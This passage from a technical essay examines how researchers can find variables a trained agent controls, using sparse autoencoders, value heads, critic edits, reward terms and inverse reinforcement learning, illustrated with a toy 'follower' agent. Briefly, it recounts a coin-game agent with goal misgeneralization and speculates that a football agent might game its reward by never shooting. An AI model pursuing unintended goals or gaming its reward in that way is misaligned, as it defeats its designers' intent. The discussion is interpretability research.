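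The robot results offer some indirect evidence that low-variance information can matter. When Jin and colleagues replaced OpenVLA's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, explained variance was between 91% and 99.9%, but the success rate dropped from 68.0% to 34.8% at one layer and to nearly zero at the three others. The behavior therefore depended on the small part that the autoencoder missed, though that part did not necessarily contain a controlled variable. OpenVLA chooses each part of a movement from 256 fixed steps, and Jin and colleagues think that small errors made it choose the wrong step and then built up. With π0.5, whose movements are continuous, the same replacement left the success rate above 95%.

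One remedy is to record activations during disturbed runs. Suppose someone occasionally picks up the follower and puts it down elsewhere. If one recorded step in ten comes just after such a move, and the separation at those steps has a variance of 100 around 3, the separation's overall variance rises to about 10.2 and its share of the total variance from 0.25% to about 9%.

The researcher does not know the controlled variable at this stage, so she would have to disturb many things at random and hope that some of the disturbances affect it. Very large disturbances could also stop the network from behaving normally. Still, the recordings are easy to collect in a simulator. Ahmed and colleagues did something similar to get examples of failure, displacing and rotating objects until π0.5 failed in 30% of its attempts.

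Another remedy is to change the loss. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* also criticizes the standard loss for counting errors in every direction equally, although only some directions affect the action. Its alternative loss for an error $e = h - \hat{h}$ is the average of $(e \cdot g)^2$ over many recorded gradients $g$, where each gradient lists how fast the log-probability of the network's action changes with each activation. On robot data, this loss lowered explained variance but preserved the predicted actions better.

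The change would have a large effect for the follower. Its action depends only on separation, so the gradient has no component along $u_1$, and an error in the beacon's position would not be penalized. However, the method would favor anything the action depends on, including the commands to move left or right.

### One quantity spread over many features

A sparse autoencoder may also fail to produce a single "separation" feature whose strength rises smoothly as the beacon moves away, because networks often encode a continuous quantity along a curve and each feature has only one direction.

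Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied such curves and surfaces, which they call manifolds, in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. The model's activations for ages, temperatures, colors and days of the week form manifolds. An autoencoder could represent a curve with a small group of features that are active together, with strengths that change along the curve. It could also cut the curve into pieces and give each piece its own feature, which they call shattering. In tests on artificial data, autoencoders used a small group when the number of features active at once suited the data, and shattered the curve when that number was too low. When it was too high, they spread the curve across many overlapping features, which the paper calls dilution.

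The features in Llama mostly showed dilution, where one variable is spread across several features. For the calendar year, some features tracked the last digit, so they were active for one year in every ten, while others tracked the decade. Someone looking at only one of these features would not guess that the variable was the year.

In the follower, this could produce one feature that is active at a separation of 2, another at 3 and another at 4. Someone who interpreted the second would propose "whether the beacon is three cells away" as the candidate. That differs from separation and is a poor candidate, because the follower couldn't determine from a "no" whether to step left or right. There might be no features for separations of 10 or 20, because the follower's control keeps those separations out of the recordings.

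Grouping the features afterwards can help. Bhalla and colleagues set $s_i = 1$ when feature $i$ is active and $-1$ when it is not, and fitted a model from physics, the Ising model, to the patterns:

$$P(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i k_i s_i\Big)$$

The $k_i$ account for how often each feature is active overall. $J_{ij}$ is positive when two features tend to be active together and negative when they exclude each other, after allowing for the other features. Features that cover neighboring pieces of one curve should have a strongly negative $J_{ij}$, because the quantity can only be at one point on the curve at a time. The method recovered known groups for temperature and color, and found a new one for how uncertain a scientific measurement is. Comparing the features' directions, the more obvious approach, did not separate the groups. The researchers describe the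 method as a workaround, because features that respond to several things at once blur the groups.

One can also build the grouping into the autoencoder by making each unit a block of, say, three directions that switch on and off together. In *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models*, a single block covered the opening of a robot's gripper, while an ordinary autoencoder had one feature for each side of the gripper. But in a test that edited where the robot registered objects in the camera image, edits to ordinary features carried over to new scenes better than edits to blocks.

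A group of features that exclude each other suggests a candidate quantity with many possible values. A researcher can plot the whole group against each logged variable and look for one that puts the features in order.

### The quantity, its reference value or the error?

A feature related to control could represent the perception $p$, the reference value $r$ or the error $r - p$. In the original follower, the reference value is always 3, so the error is 3 minus the separation, and a feature for the perception can't be distinguished from one for the error. The constant $h_0$ can absorb the fixed reference value, so no feature is needed for it.

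Suppose instead that a signal tells a modified follower to stay either three or six cells away. Moving the follower by hand then produces four combinations:

| Separation | Reference value | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | −3 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 |

The three columns are now easy to tell apart if the researcher records activations just after each change, before the follower corrects the error. Feature strengths cannot be negative, so representing the error would probably take two features, one for "too far" and one for "too close".

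Holding a feature at a fixed strength gives a further clue about what it represents. If the researcher holds the modified follower's reference at 6, it should settle six cells from the beacon. If she holds its perception at 6 while the reference is 3, it should walk right, past the beacon, and keep going, because no step it takes changes the reading. Holding a feature for "too far" active would have the same effect as holding the perception at 6.

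Researchers have already made both kinds of edit in robot experiments, although they did not describe them this way. An instruction such as "pick up the apple" works somewhat like a reference value. In *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models*, changing features at the noun made the robot go for a different object. A fixed edit to blocks of features did this in all 60 trials, and the robot finished the task with the substituted object in 93% of them. With ordinary features, the corresponding rates were 88% and 75%. Changing features in the image patches altered where the network located the objects, which is closer to falsifying a perception.

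Ahmed and colleagues separate "state" concepts, such as the bowl being grasped, from "decision" concepts, such as the gripper closing next. Decisions make poor candidates because they belong on the output side of the loop, while states are possible perceptions. But a feature's name may not be enough to tell which kind it is. When they held a π0.5 feature at a high strength, the arm moved opposite to the direction in the feature's name. The share of steps in the named direction fell from 0.36 to 0.06, compared with 0.48 for random features. They attribute this to how π0.5 encodes its decisions. A feature for a perception could cause a similar reversal, just as a thermostat with a falsely high reading lets the room cool, and holding the feature's strength fixed would not distinguish between the two explanations.

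### How much the method shapes the list

The features a researcher gets depend on the autoencoder as well as the network. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, show that each autoencoder design has a built-in assumption about how a network arranges its concepts. The ReLU encoder described above can only separate activations with a flat boundary, so it suits concepts that lie on one side of such a boundary. TopK suits concepts that differ in angle and all need the same number of dimensions. Concepts that don't fit a design's assumption tend to be missing from the features it produces.

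If the follower's layer encodes separation along a straight line, a ReLU feature can be active for all separations above 3 or all separations below 3, but not for 3 alone, because a single flat boundary can't isolate a point in the middle of a line.

The features an autoencoder learns also depend on its random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in these weights. They matched each feature in one with a partner in the other, and counted the two as shared if both their encoder and decoder vectors pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). Only 30% of features were shared for an autoencoder with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, and 42% for a smaller one on the language model Pythia 160M. When they trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about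 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others. Some of these had clear interpretations, so a researcher who trains only one autoencoder is probably missing good candidates.

It is hard to tell how many features an autoencoder has missed in a real network, because the true features are unknown. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. They gave four types of autoencoder the right number of features and the right level of sparsity. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and TopK recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were common ones. This is another bad sign for finding controlled variables, because good control makes large errors rare, so autoencoders may miss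 the features that represent them.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping some of the autoencoders' parts at or near random values. These scored close to normal autoencoders on three standard tests: 0.87 against 0.90 for feature interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted edits. We may therefore learn little about how a network works from a feature, even if its description is convincing.

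For generating candidates, the missing features are a bigger worry than the random ones, because the researcher never tests a quantity that is not among her candidates. If a random direction leads her to propose "distance to the handle", she can still disturb that distance and find out whether the robot controls it. If it doesn't, she has wasted only one test.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a more encouraging account of the differences between runs. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the language model GPT-2. About half of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. These shares are not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's because the networks and matching rules differ. Switching off a set of stable features damaged GPT-2's predictions far more than switching off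 four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features mostly responded to surface details, such as fragments of words.

Individual unstable features rarely reappeared across runs, but together they covered nearly the same region of activation space in every run. The researchers reproduced this with artificial data by squeezing 20 true features into two dimensions, where different runs divided the same plane in different ways. An unstable feature may therefore be one arbitrary piece of something real, which fits the finding that autoencoders divide continuous quantities into pieces. The researchers do not claim that every unstable feature arises this way.

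A researcher could use this by training several autoencoders, proposing candidates from the stable features one by one, and treating the unstable ones as groups. Stability is also a better guard against meaningless features than a good description. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the exercise on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, though many still got descriptions that scored well. In a robot study, Ahmed and colleagues report that two OpenVLA autoencoders shared 81–83% of their named features, which is high, but these features had already passed a strict naming rule.

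Ordinary ReLU autoencoders were the most stable in the GPT-2 experiments, with fewer than 1% of features unstable, but they explained only 83–86% of the variance, compared with 89% for the main TopK version. If the low-variance argument is right, a controlled variable could easily be in the additional variance they leave unexplained.

Benchmark scores are not much help in choosing between autoencoders. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that two of the measures in SAEBench, the standard collection of tests, could get worse as an autoencoder trained for longer. Only 7 of 34 measures reliably distinguished four variants of one design, and four of those seven measured how well the autoencoder rebuilt the activations. In the follower, an autoencoder could score almost perfectly on those four without representing separation at all. A more relevant test, used by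 the benchmark AuditBench, is whether features help someone find a behavior that was planted in a model.

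## Candidates from value heads

A value head is a more selective source of candidates than a sparse autoencoder. It learns only to predict reward, so its output should depend mainly on things that affect reward, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns to reproduce whatever varies most in a network's activations, whether or not it matters for reward. But value heads are awkward to use for this purpose, because a quantity under good control hardly changes the prediction.

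### What a value head predicts

Rewards arrive step by step, and reinforcement learning is usually concerned with their total. The return from step $t$ onward is

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \ldots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of a state is the average return the policy earns from it, so it depends on the policy as well as the state. For example, a chess position that a grandmaster would win may have a low value for a beginner.

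*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual value head as a single linear layer, $V = w \cdot h + b$, where $h$ is a vector of the network's activations and $w$ and $b$ are learned in training. The head may share most of its network with the policy or have a separate one. Researchers call the policy the actor and the value predictor the critic.

Many training programs adjust the critic with the temporal-difference error,

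$$\delta_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

If the predictions were perfect, this error would average zero. Suppose $\gamma$ is 1 and the critic predicts a return of 10. The agent then receives a reward of 1, and the critic predicts a further 7. The error is $1 + 7 - 10 = -2$, so things have gone worse than predicted.

To find moments worth examining, a researcher could list the largest of these errors in a set of recordings and look for what changed at each one. For example, if someone moves the follower ten cells away from its usual place, the predicted return drops at once and the error is strongly negative. The walk back causes no matching positive error, because the new prediction already accounts for it.

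In most actor-critic networks, the value head is not part of the control loop after training. The agent chooses actions without using the head's output, so deleting the head would not change its behavior. Q-learning is an exception, since its agents choose the action with the highest predicted return.

### Tracing a prediction to its inputs

Attribution methods score each input or activation by its contribution to an output. The simplest score is the gradient of the output with respect to that input or activation.

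Poupart (2025), in *TDHook*, computed gradients for a chess network with a policy head and a head for the chances of winning, drawing and losing. He used a position in which Black can force checkmate in two moves. The gradients for the best move favored Black's rook and bishop. The gradients for the chance of winning also favored White's queen, which a black knight could capture, and counted against Black's king and a pawn. The two heads can therefore yield different candidates, even for the same network and position. Poupart considers such gradient maps useful for basic insights but limited in predictive power.

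A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. Integrated gradients instead add up the gradients along a path from a baseline input to the actual one. *From Outcome to Representation* (2026) applies this idea to the internal activations of language models, and its scores sum to the difference in expected reward between the actual activations and the baseline.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the prediction when that input is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the inputs. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, use them to give distinct explanations of an agent's behavior, the outcomes of that behavior, and predictions of those outcomes. They warn that earlier work often confused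 the three. Attribution on a value head explains a prediction and may not explain the agent's actions.

### From a dependence to a candidate

Attribution produces a list of pixels or activations, and a researcher still has to turn it into a quantity. One workable route is:

1. Find the inputs that affect the value, and guess a quantity $q$ that they determine.
2. Change $q$ alone in a simulator, in both directions, and plot the value against it. A peak suggests a reference value.
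3. Run the test for the controlled variable on $q$, with the peak as the proposed reference value.

The coin experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* used much of this method for a different purpose. An agent learned a video game that rewarded it only for reaching a coin, which always lay beside the wall at the right end of the level. The researchers compared the critic's output on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. The predicted value was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, but the coin made no discernible difference. A gradient map highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin.

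This suggests distance from the wall as a candidate, with a reference value of zero. The researchers then made the wall permeable. The critic's value estimate was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, so an agent that controlled its distance from the wall should have stopped there or come back. The actual agent continued to the right all 114 times it reached the wall. The candidate from the critic was precise and easy to test, but the policy was not controlling it.

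### Why good control hides the peak

Suppose an agent does control a quantity $q$, with reference value $r$, and that its value head has learned this accurately. A simple form for the prediction is

$$V = V^* - k(q - r)^2$$

One can derive this form from a simple case. Suppose each step costs $c$ times the squared error, and the policy shrinks the error by a factor $\lambda$ at each step. A present error $e$ then costs

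$$ce^2(1 + \gamma\lambda^2 + \gamma^2\lambda^4 + \ldots) = \frac{c}{1 - \gamma\lambda^2}\,e^2$$

so $k = c/(1 - \gamma\lambda^2)$. The constant $V^*$ covers everything else, including the cost of later disturbances. Other smooth peaks usually have about the same shape near the top.

The gradient of the value is

$$\frac{dV}{dq} = -2k(q - r)$$

This is zero when $q = r$, and good control keeps the agent there. Gradient attribution on undisturbed runs will therefore tend to miss the controlled variable.

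For the follower, $q$ is the separation $b - x$ and $r$ is 3. In the recording described earlier, the separation is exactly 3 in three quarters of the steps, and the gradient there is zero. At separations of 2 and 4, the gradient is $2k$ and $-2k$, which cancel in an average. If the value also rose even slightly with the brightness of the room, brightness would outrank separation in the steps where the separation is 3.

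The more elaborate methods don't necessarily avoid this. With integrated gradients, people often use the average input or activation as the baseline. The follower's average separation is 3, so with this baseline a separation of 3 gets a score of zero. A baseline of zero would give it $9k$. Shapley values add up to the difference between the current prediction and the average one, which is only $0.25k$ when the separation is 3, compared with about $-100k$ when it is 13.

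Faster correction also lowers the peak. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $k$ is about $5c$ for a policy that removes a tenth of the error at each step ($\lambda = 0.9$) and $c$ for one that removes all of it in one step.

One remedy is to compute the gradient in disturbed states. When the follower is ten cells too far from the beacon, the gradient is $-20k$. Another is to measure curvature. The second derivative of $V$ is $-2k$ everywhere, including at the reference value.

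With several inputs, curvature can also show how they combine. For the follower, the second derivatives with respect to $b$ and $x$ are

$$-2k\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

If $b$ and $x$ increase by the same amount, the four terms cancel and the value does not change. The value falls if $b$ and $x$ move apart. A researcher who had thought only of the two positions could get the candidate $b - x$ from this matrix.

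Real networks make this harder. Many are built from ReLU units, so their output consists of flat pieces joined at creases, and the exact second derivative is zero almost everywhere. The researcher can instead compare values a finite distance $d$ apart:

$$\frac{V(q + d) - 2V(q) + V(q - d)}{d^2}$$

For the quadratic above, this gives $-2k$ for any $d$. The critic may also be unreliable far from the reference value, because a well-trained agent rarely goes there.

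One can also fit a simple formula to the value. In *VRAIL*, Kim, Jang and Han (2025) fitted linear and quadratic value functions to the features of a small game in which a taxi collects and delivers a passenger. Their method, meant to improve training as well as explain it, picked out meaningful subgoals such as having the passenger on board. For the follower, a linear fit to the undisturbed recording would give both positions a slope of about zero. A quadratic fit has the $b^2$, $x^2$ and $bx$ terms needed to represent the peak, but would still need disturbed data to estimate them well.

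### Quantities that the agent simply increases

Some quantities affect the predicted value but have no reference value. For example, an agent that collects points may have a value prediction of the form $V = V_0 + mc$, where $c$ is the number of points it is about to collect. The gradient with respect to $c$ is $m$ everywhere, so attribution finds $c$ easily on undisturbed runs.

| | Gradient on undisturbed runs | Gradient after a disturbance | Curvature |
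|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity kept near a reference value | Close to zero | Large, with opposite signs on the two sides | Negative |
| Quantity that the agent simply increases | $m$ | $m$ | Zero |

The quantity in the second row would fail the test for the controlled variable. If someone puts extra points in the agent's path, the agent collects them and does nothing to bring the total back down. Ordinary gradient attribution therefore favors quantities that will fail the test over those that will pass.

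This distinction is harder to draw in practice. Each extra point may add less value than the last, which gives negative curvature without a peak, so a researcher should look for a change of sign in the gradient. The recordings may also never reach the peak. Suppose a robot tries to keep its battery at 90% but is too busy to charge it above 60%. The robot's estimated value rises with charge throughout the recordings, and a researcher would have to charge the battery to 100% to discover that the robot has a reference value.

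### Networks without a value head

Many language models have no value head to examine. PPO, a widely used training method, trains a critic, but for a language model the critic is often a separate network as large as the model itself. GRPO, a popular alternative, has the model answer each question several times and uses their average reward as the baseline, so it needs no critic.

Researchers can still fit a small predictor, called a probe, to the policy's activations. In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) used linear regression to predict a model's average reward on a question. The inputs were the model's activations before and after answering, plus measures of its uncertainty about each token (roughly, each word). Across four models and several kinds of task, the probe was competitive with a separate critic of the policy's size, and often better. The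 comparison somewhat favored the probe, which had information about the model's answer that the critic lacked.

This probe gives one number for a whole question. It could help identify questions a model is likely to get wrong, but a candidate controlled variable needs a value that changes as the situation changes.

A network may also work without anything like a value. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) looked for value in transformers (the kind of network behind language models) that learn to find rewards from experience supplied as input. A decoder worked best with a discount factor of 0.4, which reduces a reward three steps away to about 6% of its worth. Such a value would be little help in finding a distant reward. The study concludes that the networks may rely more on a learned map of the space than on a value function.

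*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* reports a more general signal. It describes training language models in a maze of emotionally neutral symbols, then extracting one direction in activation space for rewarded paths and another for punished ones. The paper interprets these directions as an estimate of how well the system is doing relative to its goals, and finds that the estimate exists before the maze training. If this is right, a researcher could disturb many quantities and propose as candidates those that move the estimate most. But a low estimate would not show which quantity had gone wrong.

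### Value neurons

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, asked how many of a language model's activations, which they call neurons, a value probe needs. Their probe was a small two-layer network that took one layer's activations as input, and they trained it with temporal-difference errors. The only reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

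They then pruned the probe by removing the neurons it weighted least, and measured how well it could still tell questions the model would get right from those it would get wrong. Its accuracy hardly fell, even with less than 1% of the neurons left. They named the remaining neurons value neurons. The predictions were only moderately good before the model began its answer and considerably better at the end.

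To test whether the model's accuracy depends on these neurons, they set the top 1% to zero in a single layer of a 7-billion-parameter model and ran it on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. They did this separately for four layers. Accuracy fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3%, with a range of 1.2% to 37.0% across the layers. Zeroing the same number of random neurons left accuracy at 74.6%. They also trained a similar probe to predict the next token instead of the reward, and zeroing its top neurons left accuracy at 76.4%.

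Setting the value neurons of one layer to zero mostly damaged reasoning. Accuracy fell from 93.0% to 52.8% on school mathematics problems and from 82.2% to 66.2% on science questions. It changed little on two tests of factual recall, rising from 42.6% to 46.2% on one and falling from 27.2% to 24.2% on the other.

Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and name two possible confounds. Probes trained on different sets of answers may select different neurons, and the selected neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activations. However, they compared several established methods for selecting influential neurons and weights, and none did as much damage in the layer they checked. The most damaging of these methods lowered the MATH500 score to 65.8%, compared with 37.0% for the value neurons. They also thank Nell Watson for an independent, preregistered replication, but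 do not give its results.

Another possible explanation is answer length. A mathematics solution may run to hundreds of tokens, while the answer to a factual question may be only a few words long. The model computes each token with the damaged layer, so small errors can build up over a long answer.

Even if these doubts were settled, predicting success would not make a neuron a goal, because many things predict success without being anything the system tries to achieve. For example, Xu and colleagues found that the length of a question predicted whether models would answer correctly almost as well as the value neurons did, but this is no reason to think the models were trying to receive short questions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, question length averaged 0.62 and the value neurons averaged 0.67, and length was the better predictor for one of the four models.

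The zeroing experiment shows that reasoning depends on these neurons, but not that the model controls its predicted success. If the model did control it, lowering the prediction slightly should make the model act to raise it again, perhaps by checking its work or trying another method. The experiment measured only accuracy, so it can't show whether the model does this.

Many of the value neurons were present before reinforcement learning, which is further evidence against interpreting them as goals that the training created. Xu and colleagues compared the top 1% of value neurons in a model before and after this training. The two sets shared 28% or 29% of their combined members, depending on the training method, whereas random sets would share about 0.5%.

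Value neurons could still help a researcher generate candidates. She could watch them while she changes one aspect of a task at a time, and look for aspects where a change in either direction lowers the predicted success.

### Editing a critic's representations

In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) redirected an agent by editing its critic. The agent learns to reach a given goal, such as a spot in a maze, without any reward from the environment. Its critic represents each state $s$ as a vector $\psi(s)$ of length 1 and learns to place each state's vector close to those of the states that tend to follow it. The actor learns to prefer actions that the critic rates as likely to lead to the goal $g$.

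Under an assumption about how well the critic has learned, they proved that such an actor maximizes the discounted sum of

$$\psi(s_t) \cdot \psi(g)$$

over the coming steps. This product measures how closely the current state resembles the goal according to the critic, from −1 for opposite to 1 for identical. It is an unusually precise candidate, and it differs from the obvious one, which is distance to the goal.

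The two candidates make different predictions. When the researchers started a partly trained agent nearer to the goal, it went to the closest region that resembled the goal, even when a shorter path led directly to the real one. In another experiment, they gave a patch of one room the goal's representation. The agent then visited that room much more often, and often detoured into the patch even when it went on to reach the goal. When they gave all the states in a room the opposite representation, $-\psi(g)$, the agent avoided the room and found other routes, during training and afterwards.

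This is good evidence that similarity to the goal drives behavior in these agents. It is less clear whether they control the similarity or only increase it, because its maximum is 1 and no one can push it above that. The similarity also changes as the agent learns. Before the agent finds the goal, training lowers the similarity of places it has already searched, so a candidate location taken from the critic at one stage may be out of date at the next.

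The critic probably worked so well here because the actor's training objective was the critic's rating. This may not be true of other agents, and Bastankhah and colleagues studied only goal-reaching tasks.

### When the critic and the policy disagree

An actor and a critic need different information. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) gives the example of an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and earns a reward for each part it correctly accepts or rejects. To choose an action, the agent needs to know only whether the current part is defective. But if it always judges correctly, it earns the same reward for good and defective parts, so its expected return depends on how many parts are left. Attribution on a perfect critic would therefore yield the number of parts left as a candidate, even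 though that number has no bearing on the correct action.

Experiments on trained agents found a similar split. In a set of video games, they compared agents whose actor and critic shared a representation with agents that had a separate one for each. When the representations were separate, the actor's carried 20% less information about which level the agent was playing, and the critic's carried 35% more. The actor's also carried 23% more information about which action the agent had taken, and the critic's carried 48% less. A candidate drawn from a separate critic may therefore concern how easy the level is.

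Poupart found something comparable in an agent that balances a jointed pole and has separate policy and value networks. He trained linear probes to predict the agent's action from each layer. The probes did better on the policy network, and they could no longer recover the action from the last layers of the value network. Sharing a network should bring the policy and value representations closer together, but it doesn't guarantee that they agree. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that if the critic's part of the training dominates, a shared representation may become good for predicting value but poor for improving the policy.

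Before running a full disturbance test, a researcher can check whether the policy and the critic disagree about a candidate by examining how the policy's action depends on it. In the simple control loop, the action is $a = O(r - q)$, so its gradient with respect to $q$ is $-O$ everywhere, even at the reference value, where the gradient of the critic's prediction vanishes. An action also depends on many other things, such as obstacles and the agent's speed, so attribution on the policy alone would produce a long list of candidates. But if an agent controls $q$ and its critic is accurate, the value should peak at about the point where the policy switches from pushing $q$ up to pushing it down. In the coin game, the value peaked at the wall, but the policy pushed right on both sides of it.

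## Candidates from reward components and reconstructed rewards

A value head predicts reward, but the reward itself is also a source of candidates. Designers often write it as a weighted sum,

$$R = w_1z_1 + w_2z_2 + \ldots + w_nz_n$$

where each $z$ is a quantity that the training program measures. These terms come with names and exact definitions, which features and activations lack. If the reward is secret, or came from another network that nobody fully understands, researchers can try to reconstruct it from the trained network's behavior.

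### From a term to a candidate

Suppose the follower's designer used the reward

$$R = -(b - x - 3)^2 - 0.1m$$

where $m$ is 1 if the follower steps and 0 if it stays. The first term gives separation as a candidate, with a reference value of 3. The second gives the number of steps the follower takes, perhaps with a reference value of zero.

The follower may instead have learned to control something that correlated with a reward term during training, such as the amount of light it receives. A researcher should therefore log the simulator's variables during training and add any that correlated with a term to the list of candidates. Recordings from early in training work best because an untrained follower wanders, so the separation varies widely and its correlates are easy to spot. Later the separation hardly changes, and slight flicker in the beacon could hide the correlation between separation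 and light.

A term's weight in a reward can be a poor guide to its importance. In *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football*, Ide, Someya and colleagues (2026) scored the decisions of professional players with a reward of three terms. An attacker earns the value of any shot he takes (weight 1.0), pays a penalty if his team loses the ball outside the final third of the pitch without shooting (weight −0.5), and earns credit whenever the ball is in the final third (weight 0.2). The value of a shot estimates how likely a possession at that spot is to produce a goal, so it cannot exceed 1. But the attacker earns the third term at every time step, ten times a second, so half a second with the ball in the final third earns him as much as a shot that is certain to produce a goal.

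An agent trained on this reward might learn to keep the ball near the opponents' goal and never shoot. This is a guess, because Ide and colleagues set the weights by judgment and did not train an agent. Still, the ball's position is probably the candidate to start with in such an agent, despite its small weight.

They also split the predicted value of each action into the same parts,

$$Q = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + w_3h_3$$

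where $h_i$ is the expected future total of $z_i$. If an agent prefers a backward pass to a shot only because of $h_3$, that choice is evidence for a candidate based on the third term.

### Turning "more" into a reference value

Many reward terms are quantities to increase, such as points, speed or distance covered. These terms would fail the test as they stand, so the researcher has to recast them first.

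One way to handle a reward component with no reference value is to break it into smaller quantities that have one. For example, the number of points collected has no reference value, but the distance to the next point has a reference value of zero. The researcher can slide the point away as the agent approaches and see whether the agent follows. Similarly, the researcher can replace "ball in the final third" with the ball's distance past the line where that third begins, with any positive distance acceptable. Only disturbances that push the ball back across the line then test whether the agent controls that distance.

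In other cases, the reference value comes from a balance between terms. Suppose a vehicle earns its speed $v$ and pays a cost of $0.1v^2$:

$$R = v - 0.1v^2 = 2.5 - 0.1(v - 5)^2$$

The sum of the two terms peaks at a speed of 5, although neither term contains a target speed. If training included some wind, the vehicle should learn to hold that speed and slow down when a tailwind pushes it to 7.

Now suppose the cost depends on the engine's effort $u$ instead. In still air, let speed equal effort, so that the two rewards give the same number for everything the vehicle does. A tailwind of $d$ makes the speed $u + d$, and the second reward becomes

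$$R = u + d - 0.1u^2$$

The best effort is 5 regardless of the wind. A tailwind of 2 therefore raises the speed from 5 to 7, and the vehicle does not reduce its effort to compensate. Speed has the same weight in both rewards, but only the first produces a vehicle that controls speed. An observer could not tell from recordings made in still air which reward the designer had used.

### Inferring an unknown reward

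Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behavior and looks for a reward that would explain it. In its classical form, it seeks a reward $R$ under which the observed policy $\pi_E$ does at least as well as any other:

$$J(\pi_E; R) \ge J(\pi; R) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi$$

Here $J$ is the expected return. This condition is too weak by itself. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies it, because every policy then has the same expected return.

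A stronger assumption is that the agent chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is the action's value and $\beta$ sets how strongly the agent favors better actions. Its mistakes then reveal how good other actions are, because an action it takes almost as often as the best one must be almost as good. But *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that the reward can still vary in two ways even when such a policy is completely known.

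One of them, potential shaping, assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to every state and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$. Suppose a lamp lights one cell in the follower's row, the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, and $\Phi$ is 10 when the follower is in the lit cell and 0 otherwise. The follower gains 9 for entering the lit cell, loses 1 for each further step it spends there, and loses 10 for leaving.

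If it walks in and straight out, it gains 9 and then loses 10 a step later, which discounting reduces to 9. If it stays forever, its discounted losses also add up to $0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + \ldots = 9$. Whatever it does, the extra rewards add up to zero, or to −10 if it starts in the lit cell, so the original reward and the new one yield the same policy. But someone who recovered the new one would find three terms about the lit cell and might propose "being in the lit cell" as a candidate, although the lamp has no effect on what the follower does.

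The other freedom, called $S'$-redistribution, moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. For example, if a light comes on half the times a robot presses a button, giving the robot a reward of 5 for every press is equivalent to giving it 10 only when the light comes on. The two rewards are no longer equivalent if someone repairs the light so that it always comes on.

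For $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward that can depend on the state, the action and the next state consists of $n^2k$ numbers. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the rewards connected by the two changes form a space of $nk(n-1) + n$ dimensions. If the follower and the beacon each have 10 possible cells, there are 100 states and 3 actions, so 29,800 of the reward's 30,000 dimensions remain free. The policy fixes the other 200, which is also the number of independent probabilities needed to specify it (two for each state). Most of the freedom comes from redistribution, but a reward that depends only on the state and action would still have 100 free dimensions out of 300.

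In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) use the term "feasible set" for the rewards that fit the evidence, and point out that most existing methods pick an arbitrary member of it. Further evidence shrinks the set because a reward has to fit all the evidence. They propose choosing the answer with the smallest worst-case error across the set. A researcher looking for candidates could instead find two rewards in the set that would lead to different behavior under some change in the surroundings, and then make that change.

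In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) focus on the most informative pairs of language model responses. Each pair has one response from before the model was trained to reduce toxic language and one from after. They look for pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or nearly ties, and require the reward to separate these by a wider margin. They prove that the extra requirements shrink the set of feasible rewards. But multiplying all of a linear reward's weights by ten can meet such a margin without changing any ranking, so the proof matters in practice only if something limits the weights. Their experiments are more persuasive, because models retrained on these rewards became less toxic than models retrained on rewards from standard methods.

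### Reconstructing a language model's reward

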